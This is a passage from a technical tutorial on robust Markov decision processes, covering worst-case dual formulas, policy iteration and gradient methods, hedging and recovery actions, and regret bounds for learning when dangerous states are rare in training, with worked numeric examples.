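The dual gives the same answer at η = 10. The shortfalls are 0, 4 and 10, so the expected shortfall is 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.8. The last term is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and 10 − 1.8 − 1 = 7.2. Other cut-offs give less, such as 6.0 at η = 8 and 4.8 at η = 6. The best η is the value of the state the adversary is taking probability from. It would drop to 6 only if ρ exceeded 0.7, because the adversary would then have taken all the probability from the state worth 10.

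The minimum in the last term covers all states, including those with zero probability under the nominal model. If the nominal probabilities were 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the dual would still include the state worth 0, and the worst-case value would be 8.2, compared with a nominal value of 9.2. Under the f-divergence definition of total variation, the minimum should cover only next states with positive probability under the nominal model.

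With a KL penalty, the planner doesn't even need to search. If the adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence, then

$$\min_p\big\{\mathbb E_p[V]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q)\big\}=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]$$

and the adversary's best choice multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the same three states and β = 5:

| Value of next state | Nominal probability | exp(−V/5) | Product | Tilted probability |
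|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.301 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.255, and −5 ln 0.255 is about 6.83. This score is the expected value under the tilted probabilities, about 5.13, plus a penalty of about 1.70, which is 5 times the KL divergence of 0.34. The KL adversary changes every probability, whereas the total variation adversary doesn't change the probability of the state worth 6. The KL adversary also moves the distribution much further here, by a total variation distance of 0.33, so the scores of 7.2 and 6.83 don't compare the two distances at equal strength.

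A hard KL limit uses the same formula, with the price now the quantity to search for. In the form that He and colleagues use, the worst case within radius ρ is

$$\max_{\nu\ge 0}\Big\{-\nu\ln\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-V/\nu}\big]-\nu\rho\Big\}$$

With ρ = 0.34, the best ν in the example is about 5, and the result is 6.83 − 1.70 = 5.13. At this penalty weight, the adversary's best choice is to go exactly as far as the limit allows. Fixing ν at β and dropping the last term recovers the penalty formula.

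Both duals take averages only under the nominal model, so a learner can estimate the worst case from samples of the training environment without running the worst model.

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, had already combined nominal samples with a worst-case correction in a different way, by adapting Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts its estimate of Q(s,a) after every observed transition. Their uncertainty set is a fixed region of offsets around the unknown nominal probabilities. The learner samples the next state from the simulator, updates as usual, and adds a correction for the worst offset. Because the nominal probabilities are unknown, the learner can't exclude offsets that would push a probability below 0 or above 1, so it uses a simpler region that ignores those limits. The guarantee is weak unless the simpler region is very close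 to the true one. With a discount factor of 0.9, their bound allows an error of 82 percent of the largest action value when the gap between the regions is 0.05, and 10 percent when the gap is 0.01.

### Deterministic and random policies

With a state-action rectangular set, the worst case for one action doesn't depend on how often the policy takes the others. Each action therefore has a fixed robust value Q(s,a), and the value of randomizing is a weighted average of these values. This average can't exceed the highest Q(s,a), so always taking the action with that value is optimal. If several actions tie, any mixture of them is also optimal.

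With a state-wise set, the adversary makes one choice that covers all the actions in the state. The planner picks a distribution d over actions, and the equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_{d}\;\min_{(p_a)\in\mathcal P(s)}\;\sum_a d(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_a(s')V(s')\Big]$$

The minimum is now outside the sum over actions, so a policy that mixes actions can force the adversary to compromise, as the coin toss did in the snowplough example. In each state the planner must find a *saddle point*, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that an optimal policy without memory still exists, although in some problems every optimal policy is random.

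Random policies can be hard to explain and to compute exactly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a treatment policy in healthcare, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners that a random number generator makes part of the decision. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the only optimal policy for a state-wise problem can have irrational probabilities even when all the inputs are rational. A computer that works in exact fractions can only approximate such a policy.

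### Exact solutions by policy iteration

Value iteration approaches the robust value without necessarily reaching it. When the set is state-action rectangular, *policy iteration* can find the exact value. The planner computes the worst-case value of her current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. If the owner of the press starts with a policy of always running at full speed, that policy's robust value is 71.9. Running at half speed for one day and at full speed afterward is worth 8 + 0.9 × 71.9 = 72.7, so she switches to half speed. Always running at half speed is worth 80 and no further change helps, so she has the optimal policy after one switch.

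Each round takes more computation than a sweep because evaluating a policy means solving the adversary's planning problem, but recent work shows that the total computation is still moderate. An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if a polynomial in the size of the problem bounds its number of arithmetic operations, however many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sets that limit the largest change in any single probability. Zhong and Ye improve the bounds for those sets and for total variation sets, and extend the result to Wasserstein sets and to sets that place separate upper and lower limits on each probability.

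One linear program can solve an ordinary Markov decision process, but adding the adversary directly can make the problem nonconvex and therefore much harder to solve. Earlier convex versions were only approximate. Zhong and Ye write a finite series of policy-iteration steps into a single linear program, whose solutions give the exact robust value and all the optimal policies that don't depend on the past. Planners can therefore use any general linear programming software.

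All these bounds hold for a fixed discount factor and can grow as it approaches 1. If the discount factor is part of the input, an equally compact linear program would also yield the fast algorithm that researchers have long sought for parity games, a class of two-player games. Problems that measure the long-run average reward have no discount factor. *Vector Bellman Theory* covers them with an anchored iteration, which averages each new estimate with a fixed starting point to keep the estimates stable.

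### Following the gradient

The methods so far store a number for every state. A robot whose state includes the angles and speeds of its joints has too many states for that, so engineers usually define the policy with adjustable parameters and improve it in small steps. *Policy-gradient* methods compute the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the objective fastest.

For a robust objective, the planner first finds the worst model for the current policy, then computes the ordinary gradient in that model. Li and colleagues show that, at almost every policy, the slope with respect to the probability of action a in state s is

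$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s under its worst model, and Q is the action value in that model. The exceptions are policies at which the worst model changes abruptly. If two next states swap places in the order of values, the adversary moves its probability from one to the other, and the slope jumps.

These jumps make guarantees harder to obtain. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) considers an adversary that alters only the rewards, within limits that keep the objective smooth. Under those limits, a gradient method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best policy. For uncertain transitions, the paper cites a bound proportional to 1/ε⁴ from *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022), so halving the error multiplies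 the bound by 16.

Li and colleagues obtain a much better rate for state-action rectangular sets with *mirror descent*. One common form multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is the step size and Q the robust action value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the step sizes grow steadily, the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each halving of the error adds roughly the same number of steps. Very large steps put nearly all the probability on the best action, as policy iteration does. An action with probability zero stays at zero because the update only multiplies existing probabilities.

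This fast rate assumes that the planner can compute the robust action values exactly. Li and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough for a learner that has to estimate these values from the nominal environment. They reject running the policy in its worst environment to measure the gradient, arguing that a robust method should not have to deploy the policy there.

They also found a difference from ordinary planning that affects any method of this kind. In an ordinary problem, the old policy's action values, averaged over the states that the new policy visits, give the exact gain from switching. In a robust problem, they give only a lower bound on the gain, because the adversary responds to the switch. In their example, the adversary sends the agent from state c to either a or b. The penalty in b is always 1. The penalty in a is more than 1 if the agent goes left and zero if it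 goes right. The adversary always chooses a when the policy goes left, but switches to b when the policy goes right, which lowers the penalty to 1. The predicted gain is zero because the agent no longer visits a, even though the improvement comes entirely from changing the action there.

Non-rectangular sets remain difficult. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) provides a method that finds the worst model by randomised search and guarantees global optimality. The paper describes this search as inefficient, which is expected because the underlying problem is NP-hard.

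### Solving a series of ordinary problems

Zouitine and colleagues avoid the minimum inside each backup by solving ordinary problems one after another. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), works as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary problem for the current model and store its optimal action values.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest of all the values stored so far.
3. Form a candidate policy that chooses the action with the highest of these numbers in each state.
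4. Search the uncertainty set for the model in which the candidate does worst from the starting state.
5. Stop if the candidate's value in that model matches the prediction from step 2. Otherwise make it the current model and return to step 1.

For the press, full speed is the best policy under the nominal model, with a value of 85.9. The worst model for that policy has a breakdown probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.4, which lower its value to 71.9. In this second model, half speed is the best policy, with a value of 80, while running at full speed once and at half speed afterwards gives 78.9. No model in the set lowers the value of half speed below 80, so it has a better worst case than full speed, and the method stops with the correct policy after solving two ordinary problems.

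The stored values are optimistic because each comes from a planner that knows which model it faces. The prediction therefore starts too high and can only fall as models are added. If the prediction equals the candidate's true worst-case value, the candidate is optimal, because the best robust value lies between the two. However, step 4 may return a model already in the collection while the two values still differ, and the method then makes no further progress. Zouitine and colleagues therefore prove only that the predictions converge, not that they converge to the robust value.

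IWOCS takes less computation than robust value iteration because it searches for a bad model only once per round, whereas robust value iteration solves the inner minimisation for every state and action in every sweep. IWOCS also works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For simulated robots, Zouitine and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each model. A network's values are unreliable in states its training never reached, so they added a check that excludes a network wherever it lacks data. If no network passes the check, the robot uses a default policy trained on randomly varied simulators.

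They tested this version on 11 robot control tasks in which the robot's mass, the friction and sometimes a third quantity could vary. They took the worst result over a grid of settings and scaled it so that a standard algorithm trained only on the default simulator scores 0 and M2TD3, a leading method that trains against a learned adversary, scores 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88, or 2.04 when it searched for the worst model on a grid. Two hopping-robot tasks, at 6.5 and 4.9, account for much of the 2.04 average, and the median is 1.18. The grid version scored below 0.3 on the two tasks with Ant, a four-legged robot. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the worst settings there, with almost no mass or friction, made the robot's motion too chaotic to learn from. The uncertainty sets in these tests aren't rectangular, so the theory behind the method doesn't strictly apply to them.

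## Why an action that looks inferior can be necessary

The owner of the press ran it at half speed, although full speed earns more under her nominal model. Robust policies often include such seemingly inferior actions, for different reasons. An action may be a *hedge*, which earns slightly less in the expected environment but loses less in a bad one. It may be a *recovery* action, which matters only in states that never occur under the nominal model. Or it may be useful only as part of a *mixture*, where the policy chooses at random so that the adversary can't prepare for a single action.

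### Hedging

A courier can take a short route over a bridge or a long route around the river. The short route gives a reward of 10 if the bridge is open, which has probability 0.95, and 0 if it is closed. The long route always gives 8. Under the nominal model, the short route has an expected reward of 9.5, so an ordinary planner takes it.

With a total variation set of radius ρ, the adversary can raise the probability that the bridge is closed by ρ, which lowers the value of the short route to 10 × (0.95 − ρ). If the adversary may use only the next states that the nominal model allows for each action, the long route keeps its value of 8 because its outcome is certain. If the adversary may introduce new next states, it can make the long route fail with probability ρ, which lowers its value to 8 × (1 − ρ).

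| Radius ρ | Short route | Long route, nominal next states only | Long route, new next states allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 |

With only nominal next states allowed, the long route is better once ρ exceeds 0.15. If new next states are also allowed, the short route stays better until ρ reaches 0.75. At a radius of 0.2, the better route therefore depends on which set is used. A courier who takes the long route because she wrongly believes it can't fail has a worst case of 6.4, when the short route would have given her 7.5. If she instead takes the short route because she wrongly believes both can fail, her worst case is 7.5, when the long route would have given her 8.

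The other distance measures also give different answers. KL and chi-square sets never add next states, so the long route becomes better once the set is large enough to raise the chance of a closed bridge from 0.05 to 0.20, which takes a KL radius of 0.14 or a chi-square radius of 0.47. A contamination set in which the arbitrary part may include failure multiplies both routes' values by 1 − ρ, so the short route stays better at every ρ below 1. Before trusting any of these answers, the courier has to ask why she considers the long route certain. If she has only never seen it blocked, the set should allow it to fail. If she knows that nothing can block it, she can set its radius to zero, as the driver did for a valley that never freezes.

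At ρ = 0.15, both routes have a worst case of 8 if the adversary is restricted to the nominal next states. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes breaking such ties in favour of the policy that does best when the environment is not adversarial. Here that is the short route, which is worth 9.5 under the nominal model.

A hedge can look much worse than the long route does here. Panaganti and Kalathil tested robust policies on the gambler's problem, in which a player bets on coin flips until she has 100 dollars or nothing. They planned for a coin that wins 60 percent of the time. When they lowered that chance, the ordinary policy won far less often, and the robust policy consistently did better than the ordinary one.

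For a player trying to turn 50 dollars into 100, a poor bet can become the right one when the odds change. If she bets one dollar at a time on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, she is almost certain to reach 100 dollars, whereas staking all 50 at once succeeds only 60 percent of the time. If the coin lands heads only 40 percent of the time, the single large bet still succeeds 40 percent of the time, but betting a dollar at a time succeeds about once in 640 million attempts, because a small disadvantage repeated over many flips is almost impossible to overcome. The two methods are equally good with a fair coin, so the ranking reverses once the chance of heads falls from 60 percent to below 50 percent.

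In the left-right example that Li and colleagues use, the preferred direction reverses much sooner. With 99 links in the chain on the left, the advantage of going left disappears once each link can fail with probability 0.0001. At the failure probability of 0.01 considered earlier, even a coin toss between the two directions is worth 0.69, against 0.37 for going left. Going right protects against these failures and loses only 0.01 under the nominal model. The links never fail in the nominal model, so this reversal also depends on an uncertainty set that allows next states the nominal model rules out. A KL set doesn't allow them, so going left stays better at any radius.

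Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to sparse reward, meaning the agent earns nothing until it completes the whole chain. They believe this is one of a few important causes of fragile behaviour in existing reinforcement learning applications, because many of them also have sparse rewards. The example shows that the effect can be severe, but they do not measure how often sparse reward causes fragile behaviour in practice.

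With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, a policy that is optimal for the nominal model can lose at most 1/(1 − γ) by not hedging against other models. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that in some problems this policy's worst-case value is lower than the robust policy's by a fixed fraction of that maximum, however close γ is to 1. Their uncertainty set contains only two models, so a loss this large doesn't require an adversary with many options. The theorem doesn't show that such problems are typical.

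### Recovery

A hedge changes what the agent does under the nominal model. Some actions don't reduce its reward under that model because it never reaches the states where it would take them. Lu and colleagues construct a small example with a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. The agent starts in the good state and collects rewards for three steps. Under the nominal model, it never leaves the good state. If it were in the bad state at the second step, one action would return it to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q.

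Take p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and a total variation radius of 0.1, with new next states allowed. The robust Bellman equation gives the worst case, working backwards:

1. At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
2. At step 2, the adversary moves the agent out of the good state with probability 0.1, so that state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. In the bad state, the adversary lowers the chance of recovery by 0.1. The state is therefore worth 0.7 with the better action and 0.2 with the worse one.
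3. At step 1, the good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.78 with the better recovery action, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.73 with the worse one.

Under the nominal model, the total is 3 whichever action the agent would take in the bad state, so an experimenter who runs both policies in the training environment will see no difference. With a KL set, the robust value is also 3 for both, because the adversary can't move the agent to the bad state.

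The difference of 0.05 is small because the agent has only one chance to recover. In general, the difference is ρ × (p − q), the probability of being pushed into the bad state multiplied by the advantage of the better action. If the same transition probabilities applied for 100 steps, the worst-case total would be about 88 with the better action and 68 with the worse one, while the nominal total would be 100 with either action.

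An action needed for recovery can also look inferior under the nominal model, rather than irrelevant. Suppose the better recovery action needs a tool that the agent must carry from the start, as a driver carries a spare tyre. Carrying it lowers the nominal total from 3 to 2.97 but raises the worst-case total from 2.73 to 2.75. The tool improves the worst-case total once ρ exceeds 0.06.

Whether an ordinary planner overlooks recovery depends on how she plans. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes between policies that are optimal from one starting state and *uniformly optimal* policies, which are optimal from every state. A policy that is optimal from only one starting state may take any action in states it never visits. Value iteration over all states finds a uniformly optimal policy, so a planner who uses it with the nominal model would choose the action with p = 0.8 in the bad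 state, even though she never expects to be there. She loses this guarantee if she leaves out unreachable states to save computing time. A learner who sees only the states that training produces never has it. Lu and colleagues use this example to prove their result on the limits of learning from interaction.

### Mixing

A ship's radio operator has to send a report on one of two channels. Interference blocks one of them, and she does not know which. A report that gets through is worth 1. If she always uses the same channel, it may be the blocked one, so her worst-case value is 0. If she tosses a coin to choose, the report gets through with probability 0.5 whichever channel is blocked. If she uses the first channel with probability d, her worst-case expected value is the smaller of d and 1 − d, which is highest when d is 0.5.

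As with the snowplough, the coin toss helps only if the interference is in place before the operator draws the channel. A jammer who hears which channel she is using and then blocks it reduces the value of every policy to 0. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies robust problems by what each side knows, including how much of the past the controller and the adversary may use. The operator has to work out what the real source of interference knows when it acts before she can tell whether randomness will help.

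Neither channel looks worse in this symmetric example. Suppose instead that the main channel carries 10 messages a minute in calm weather and 4 in a storm, while a backup channel carries 2 in calm weather and 8 in a storm. The nominal forecast is calm weather.

| Policy | Calm | Storm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel only | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Backup channel only | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Each half the time | 6 | 6 | 6 |

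The backup has a lower nominal value and a lower worst case than the main channel, yet the best robust policy uses it half the time because it does well in the weather that hurts the main channel. The nominal value and the worst case don't measure this advantage. The operator therefore has a reason to randomise even when she knows all four numbers. Entropy methods, by contrast, reward randomness during training partly so that a learner keeps trying actions.

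Randomising between actions doesn't help the agent if one change hurts all the actions together. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies sets in which a few shared factors determine the transitions and the adversary sets each factor separately. These sets link different states and actions, but they always have an optimal policy that does not randomise, because the worst setting of each factor is the same whichever action the agent takes.

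Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, make a stronger claim about randomness: the nominally best policy can do worse than one that picks actions uniformly at random. In their example, the agent makes one choice that matters. It then ends up in a good state, which pays a total of 1 over the rest of the episode, or a bad one, which pays −1. The preferred action reaches the good state with a probability above one half, say 0.6, and the other action reaches it with probability 0.5. Their proof lowers the success probability of the preferred action and leaves the other unchanged. The claim depends on that choice, as a comparison with other adversaries shows:

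| Probability that the adversary may move to the bad state | Preferred action | Other action | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 from the preferred action only | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.15 from each action separately | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.30 in total, shared between the actions | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

If the adversary has the same separate allowance for each action, both actions lose equally and the preferred one stays ahead, so the example doesn't support the claim. The claim does hold for the state-wise set that Dong and colleagues also define, in which the actions share one allowance. If the policy always takes the preferred action, the adversary uses the whole allowance on that action. If the policy chooses between the two actions by coin toss, it loses only half as much however the adversary divides the allowance, and in this case the coin toss is the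 best policy.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the nominal policy is not robust "even under the slightest perturbation". A tiny perturbation is enough to reverse the order if the preferred action's advantage is also tiny, but then the loss is equally tiny. With a shared allowance, the coin toss is never better by more than the total probability that the adversary may move. Lu and colleagues found an error in the article's proof about learning speed, but it doesn't affect this example.

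### Deciding which actions to keep

Deleting an action early saves the work of evaluating it and, for a learner, of gathering data on it. The number of samples in Lu and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the number of actions. A common-sense rule would delete any action whose nominal value is well below the best.

In the courier's problem, that rule removes the long route, which has a nominal value of 8, compared with 9.5 for the short route. If the adversary is limited to next states that are possible under the nominal model, removing the long route lowers the best robust value from 8 to 7.5 at ρ = 0.2 and to 4.5 at ρ = 0.5. If the adversary can also use new next states, removing it doesn't lower the best robust value up to ρ = 0.75, and lowers it by at most 0.4 after that. The nominal values are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

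A better test compares robust action values across all the radii that the planner considers plausible. For sets in which the adversary answers each action separately, it works as follows:

1. Choose the smallest and largest plausible radius and some values in between. If it is unclear whether new next states can occur, include both kinds of set.
2. At each radius, compute the robust value Q(s,a) of every action in every state, including states that the nominal model never reaches.
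3. Keep every action that has the highest value in its state at one or more of these radii.
4. Before deleting any other action, check that it could not be the best at a radius between the ones tested.

The last step is easier than it sounds because robust values can only fall as the radius grows. If one action's value at the smaller of two radii is below another action's value at the larger one, the first action is worse at every radius in between. Suppose the courier is sure that ρ is at most 0.1. The long route is worth 8 at ρ = 0 and the short route is still worth 8.5 at ρ = 0.1, so she can delete the long route whichever next states are possible. If ρ might be 0.2, the short route's value could fall to 7.5, and she has to keep both. The same comparison works when the routes have different radii, because it compares the long route's best plausible value with the short route's worst.

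Step 2 preserves recovery actions because it includes unreachable states. In the example by Lu and colleagues, the two actions in the bad state have robust values of 0.7 and 0.2 when measured from that state. A planner who compared only the values from the start would see 2.78 and 2.73, or no difference at all under the nominal model.

Panaganti and Kalathil ran a related sweep on FrozenLake, a grid of slippery tiles that an agent has to cross without falling into the water. They computed a robust policy for each radius from 0.1 to 1.6 and played 1,000 games with each policy in environments that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. The policy for radius 1.2 won most often across all the levels of randomness. They define total variation as half the summed difference, which can't exceed 1, so they presumably left out the halving here. That would make the best radius 0.6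 under their definition. Their sweep is a way to choose one policy by its results in test environments, whereas the test above uses the range of radii to decide which actions remain available.

A planner can also discard some actions before she has finished computing the robust values. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, describes such a test for policy iteration. Let V be the robust value of the current policy, and let Q(s,a) be the worst-case value of taking action a once and following that policy afterwards. The *gain* in a state is the amount by which the best Q exceeds V there. If M is the largest gain in any state and m the smallest, the planner can delete action a in state s when

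$$Q(s,a)\;<\;\max_b Q(s,b)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(M-m)$$

The last term is a safety margin equal to the largest change that later improvements to the policy could make to the comparison between the two actions.

Suppose the print shop's owner could also leave the press idle for a day, earning nothing but avoiding any risk of a breakdown. In the first round of her policy iteration, one day at half speed raised the robust value of a working press from 71.9 to 72.7, a gain of 0.8. The gain for a broken press is zero because she has no choice to make there. With γ = 0.9, the margin is about 7.3, so she can delete any action worth less than about 65.4. Leaving the press idle is worth 0.9 × 71.9 = 64.7, so she can delete it. She can't yet delete full speed, although its robust value is already lower than that of half speed. When policy iteration finishes, the gains and the margin are zero, so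 she can delete every action with a lower robust value than the best. These deletions are safe only for the radius she used, and she has to repeat the test for any other radius.

None of these comparisons is safe when the adversary makes one choice for all the actions in a state. Using them, the operator would delete her backup channel, which has the lower value both in the forecast weather and in its own worst case, and her guarantee would drop from 6 to 4. With state-wise sets, she can delete an action if some other action does at least as well under every model, because she can then move all its probability to the other action without loss. If a storm slowed the main channel only to 9 messages a minute, the main channel would beat the backup in both kinds of weather, and she could delete the backup. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*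 (2024) cites more general conditions under which a single action per state is enough for state-wise sets. If neither this test nor those conditions apply, she has to solve for the best mixture first and see which actions it uses.

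## Exploring when the dangerous states are rarely seen in training

The planner in the examples so far was given the nominal model. A learner has to estimate it from experience, and the difficulty depends mainly on whether the learner can choose which states to collect data from.

### Querying a simulator

A driver with a generative model can sample skids as often as she likes, so how much data she needs is a purely statistical question. In an ordinary problem with S states, A actions and an effective horizon of H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best takes about H³SA/ε² samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

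Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how robustness changes this number. Lu and colleagues give their result for total variation sets as

$$\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\;\frac{H^{2}SA}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

with a lower bound of the same order. If H is 100 and the radius is 0.1, the robust problem takes about a tenth of the data that the ordinary one does. For chi-square sets the data needed rises with the radius instead. Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, quote the bound of Shi and colleagues as (1 + ρ)H⁴SA/ε².

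Under total variation, robust learning takes less data because the best and worst robust values differ by at most 1/ρ, which reduces the harm from misjudging where an action leads. Chi-square sets can magnify a sampling error. Suppose a learner estimates the chance of a breakdown as 0.001 when it is really 0.002. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case chances are 0.101 and 0.102, so the error stays at 0.001. With a chi-square radius of 1, they are 0.033 and 0.047, so the error is 14 times as large.

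### A state that training never reaches

When a learner has only the training environment, researchers usually measure its progress by its *regret*, the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\Big)$$

Here V* is the best robust value from the starting state, and the other term is the robust value of the policy used in episode k. If regret grows like √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of episodes quadruples. The average shortfall does not shrink towards zero if regret grows in proportion to K.

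Lu and colleagues prove that the second case can't be avoided in general. For total variation sets that admit new next states, they construct two problems such that every learning algorithm has regret of at least order ρHK on one of them. Both problems are built from the example with a good state and a bad state. They have the same two recovery actions but differ in which one is better.

With a radius of 0.1 and recovery chances of 0.8 and 0.3, the argument runs as follows:

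1. In training, the agent never leaves the good state, so every episode produces the same record in both problems.
2. The record therefore can't tell the learner which problem it is in, so it has to use the same rule for the bad state in both.
3. If that rule takes the first action with probability d, it loses 0.05 × (1 − d) of robust value in the first problem and 0.05 × d in the second.
4. The larger of these losses is at least 0.025, whatever d is.

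After a million episodes, the regret is at least 25,000 in one of the two problems. The learner can't detect this because it observes only its training rewards, which are perfect. Linking many copies of the example into a longer problem introduces the factor H.

Trying every action doesn't help, since both actions in the good state lead back to the good state. Entropy bonuses, which reward random behaviour, would fail for the same reason. The training environment lacks transition support for the bad state, and no policy can change that. With a simulator, 20 queries of each action in the bad state are enough to identify the better one with a probability of more than 99.9 percent. Lu and colleagues note that a fixed dataset with good coverage also solves the problem.

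Learning can remain hard even when the training environment reaches the bad state with positive probability. Lu and colleagues change the example so that the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^−H, where H is the horizon. Every state is now reachable in training, but at a horizon of 30 the transition happens about once in a billion steps. The learner would need a number of episodes exponential in H to learn anything about recovery.

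Dong and colleagues had earlier claimed a regret of order √K for total variation sets, assuming that the nominal model gives every state a positive probability after every action. Lu and colleagues say the proof misuses one of its lemmas, which invalidates the claimed regret. He and colleagues, who cite the later conference version, report essential flaws in two lemmas and also consider the results invalid. The example with probability 2^−H suggests that repairing the proof would not be enough, because any correct version would need either a lower limit on the nominal model's probabilities or a regret bound that grows very large when they are tiny.

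### Making the worst state worthless

One approach is to assume that the worst state is a *fail-state*, which gives no reward and leads only to itself or to other fail-states. Every policy has zero value there, so the learner does not need to know how to act.

Suppose the two-state example also has a wrecked state, worth 0. The adversary now sends the agent from the good state to the wreck rather than to the bad state, which is worth 0.7 with the better recovery action. The robust value from the start is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.71, whichever recovery action the agent would take. The learner therefore has no regret from its choice of recovery action, but it has not learned to recover. Its guarantee still holds in an environment that pushes it into the bad state, since no state is worth less than the wreck, but it could have done better there.

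He and colleagues prove a general version of this. With a total variation set and fail-states, the worst-case model never assigns a higher probability than the nominal model to any state that isn't a fail-state. A state rarely visited in training is therefore also rare in the worst case, unless it is a fail-state, where actions don't matter.

Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition called *vanishing minimal value*, which requires the lowest robust value of any state at the first step to be zero. They give an example that satisfies it without a fail-state. Under the nominal model, an agent in a poor state has a chance of exactly ρ of moving to a rich one before the episode ends. The adversary can reduce that chance to zero, so the poor state has a robust value of zero.

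Under this condition, the total variation set behaves like a set that contains no new next states. For any values V whose minimum is zero, they prove that

$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]=(1-\rho)\,\min_{p:\,p(s')\le q(s')/(1-\rho)}\mathbb E_p[V]$$

For example, the three next states from the dual calculation are worth 10, 6 and 0, their nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the radius is 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the state worth 10 to a state worth 0, where it adds nothing to the mean. The remaining probabilities, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, add up to 0.9. Dividing them by 0.9 gives the distribution 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, which has a mean of 8. Multiplying that mean by 0.9 gives 7.2, as before. No next state in the rescaled distribution is more than 1/0.9 times as likely as under the nominal model, and a next state with nominal probability zero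 still has probability zero.

The cap lets the adversary make a rare state up to 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely at each step, but the factor 1 − ρ shrinks the value of reaching that state by the same proportion. The two effects cancel over many steps, so the adversary can't make a very rare state important.

The same balance limits what Lu and colleagues can prove for sets that directly cap the ratio between model probabilities, because their result covers these sets only if the discount factor is at most the inverse of the cap. If the adversary may make a next state four times as likely, the discount factor can be at most 0.25. A reward three steps away then counts for less than 2 percent of an immediate one, and few practical problems have so short a horizon.

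Whether a problem has a worthless worst state is partly a modelling decision. In their inventory application, Lu and colleagues group severe backlogs into one absorbing emergency state with no reward. That's reasonable if the shop would close at that point, but if it could recover, the model would leave out the decisions that a robust policy most needs to get right.

### Counting visits to the rare states

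He and colleagues drop the fail-states and assume instead that training visits the important states often enough. For each policy they compare two frequencies: how often it visits a state at a given step under its worst model, and how often it does so under the nominal model. The *supremal visitation ratio* is the largest ratio between them:

$$C=\sup_{\pi,\,h,\,s}\;\frac{\text{chance of being in } s \text{ at step } h \text{ under the worst model for } \pi}{\text{chance of being in } s \text{ at step } h \text{ under the nominal model}}$$

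Without an adversary, the ratio is 1. In the two-state example it is infinite, because the agent reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 under the worst model and never under the nominal model. If the nominal probability were 0.001, the worst-model probability would be 0.101 and the ratio would be about 101. The learner would then reach the bad state at the second step about once in a thousand episodes. Forty visits, enough to tell the recovery actions apart, would take about 40,000 episodes.

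He and colleagues assume that the ratio is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. They prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(CK) on some problem, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the ratio. They also construct problems in which one critical state is exponentially rare in training but common in the worst case. In these problems the ratio is 2^(2A) and the regret is at least of order 2^A √K. With ten actions, the ratio is about a million and the regret is about a thousand times √K.

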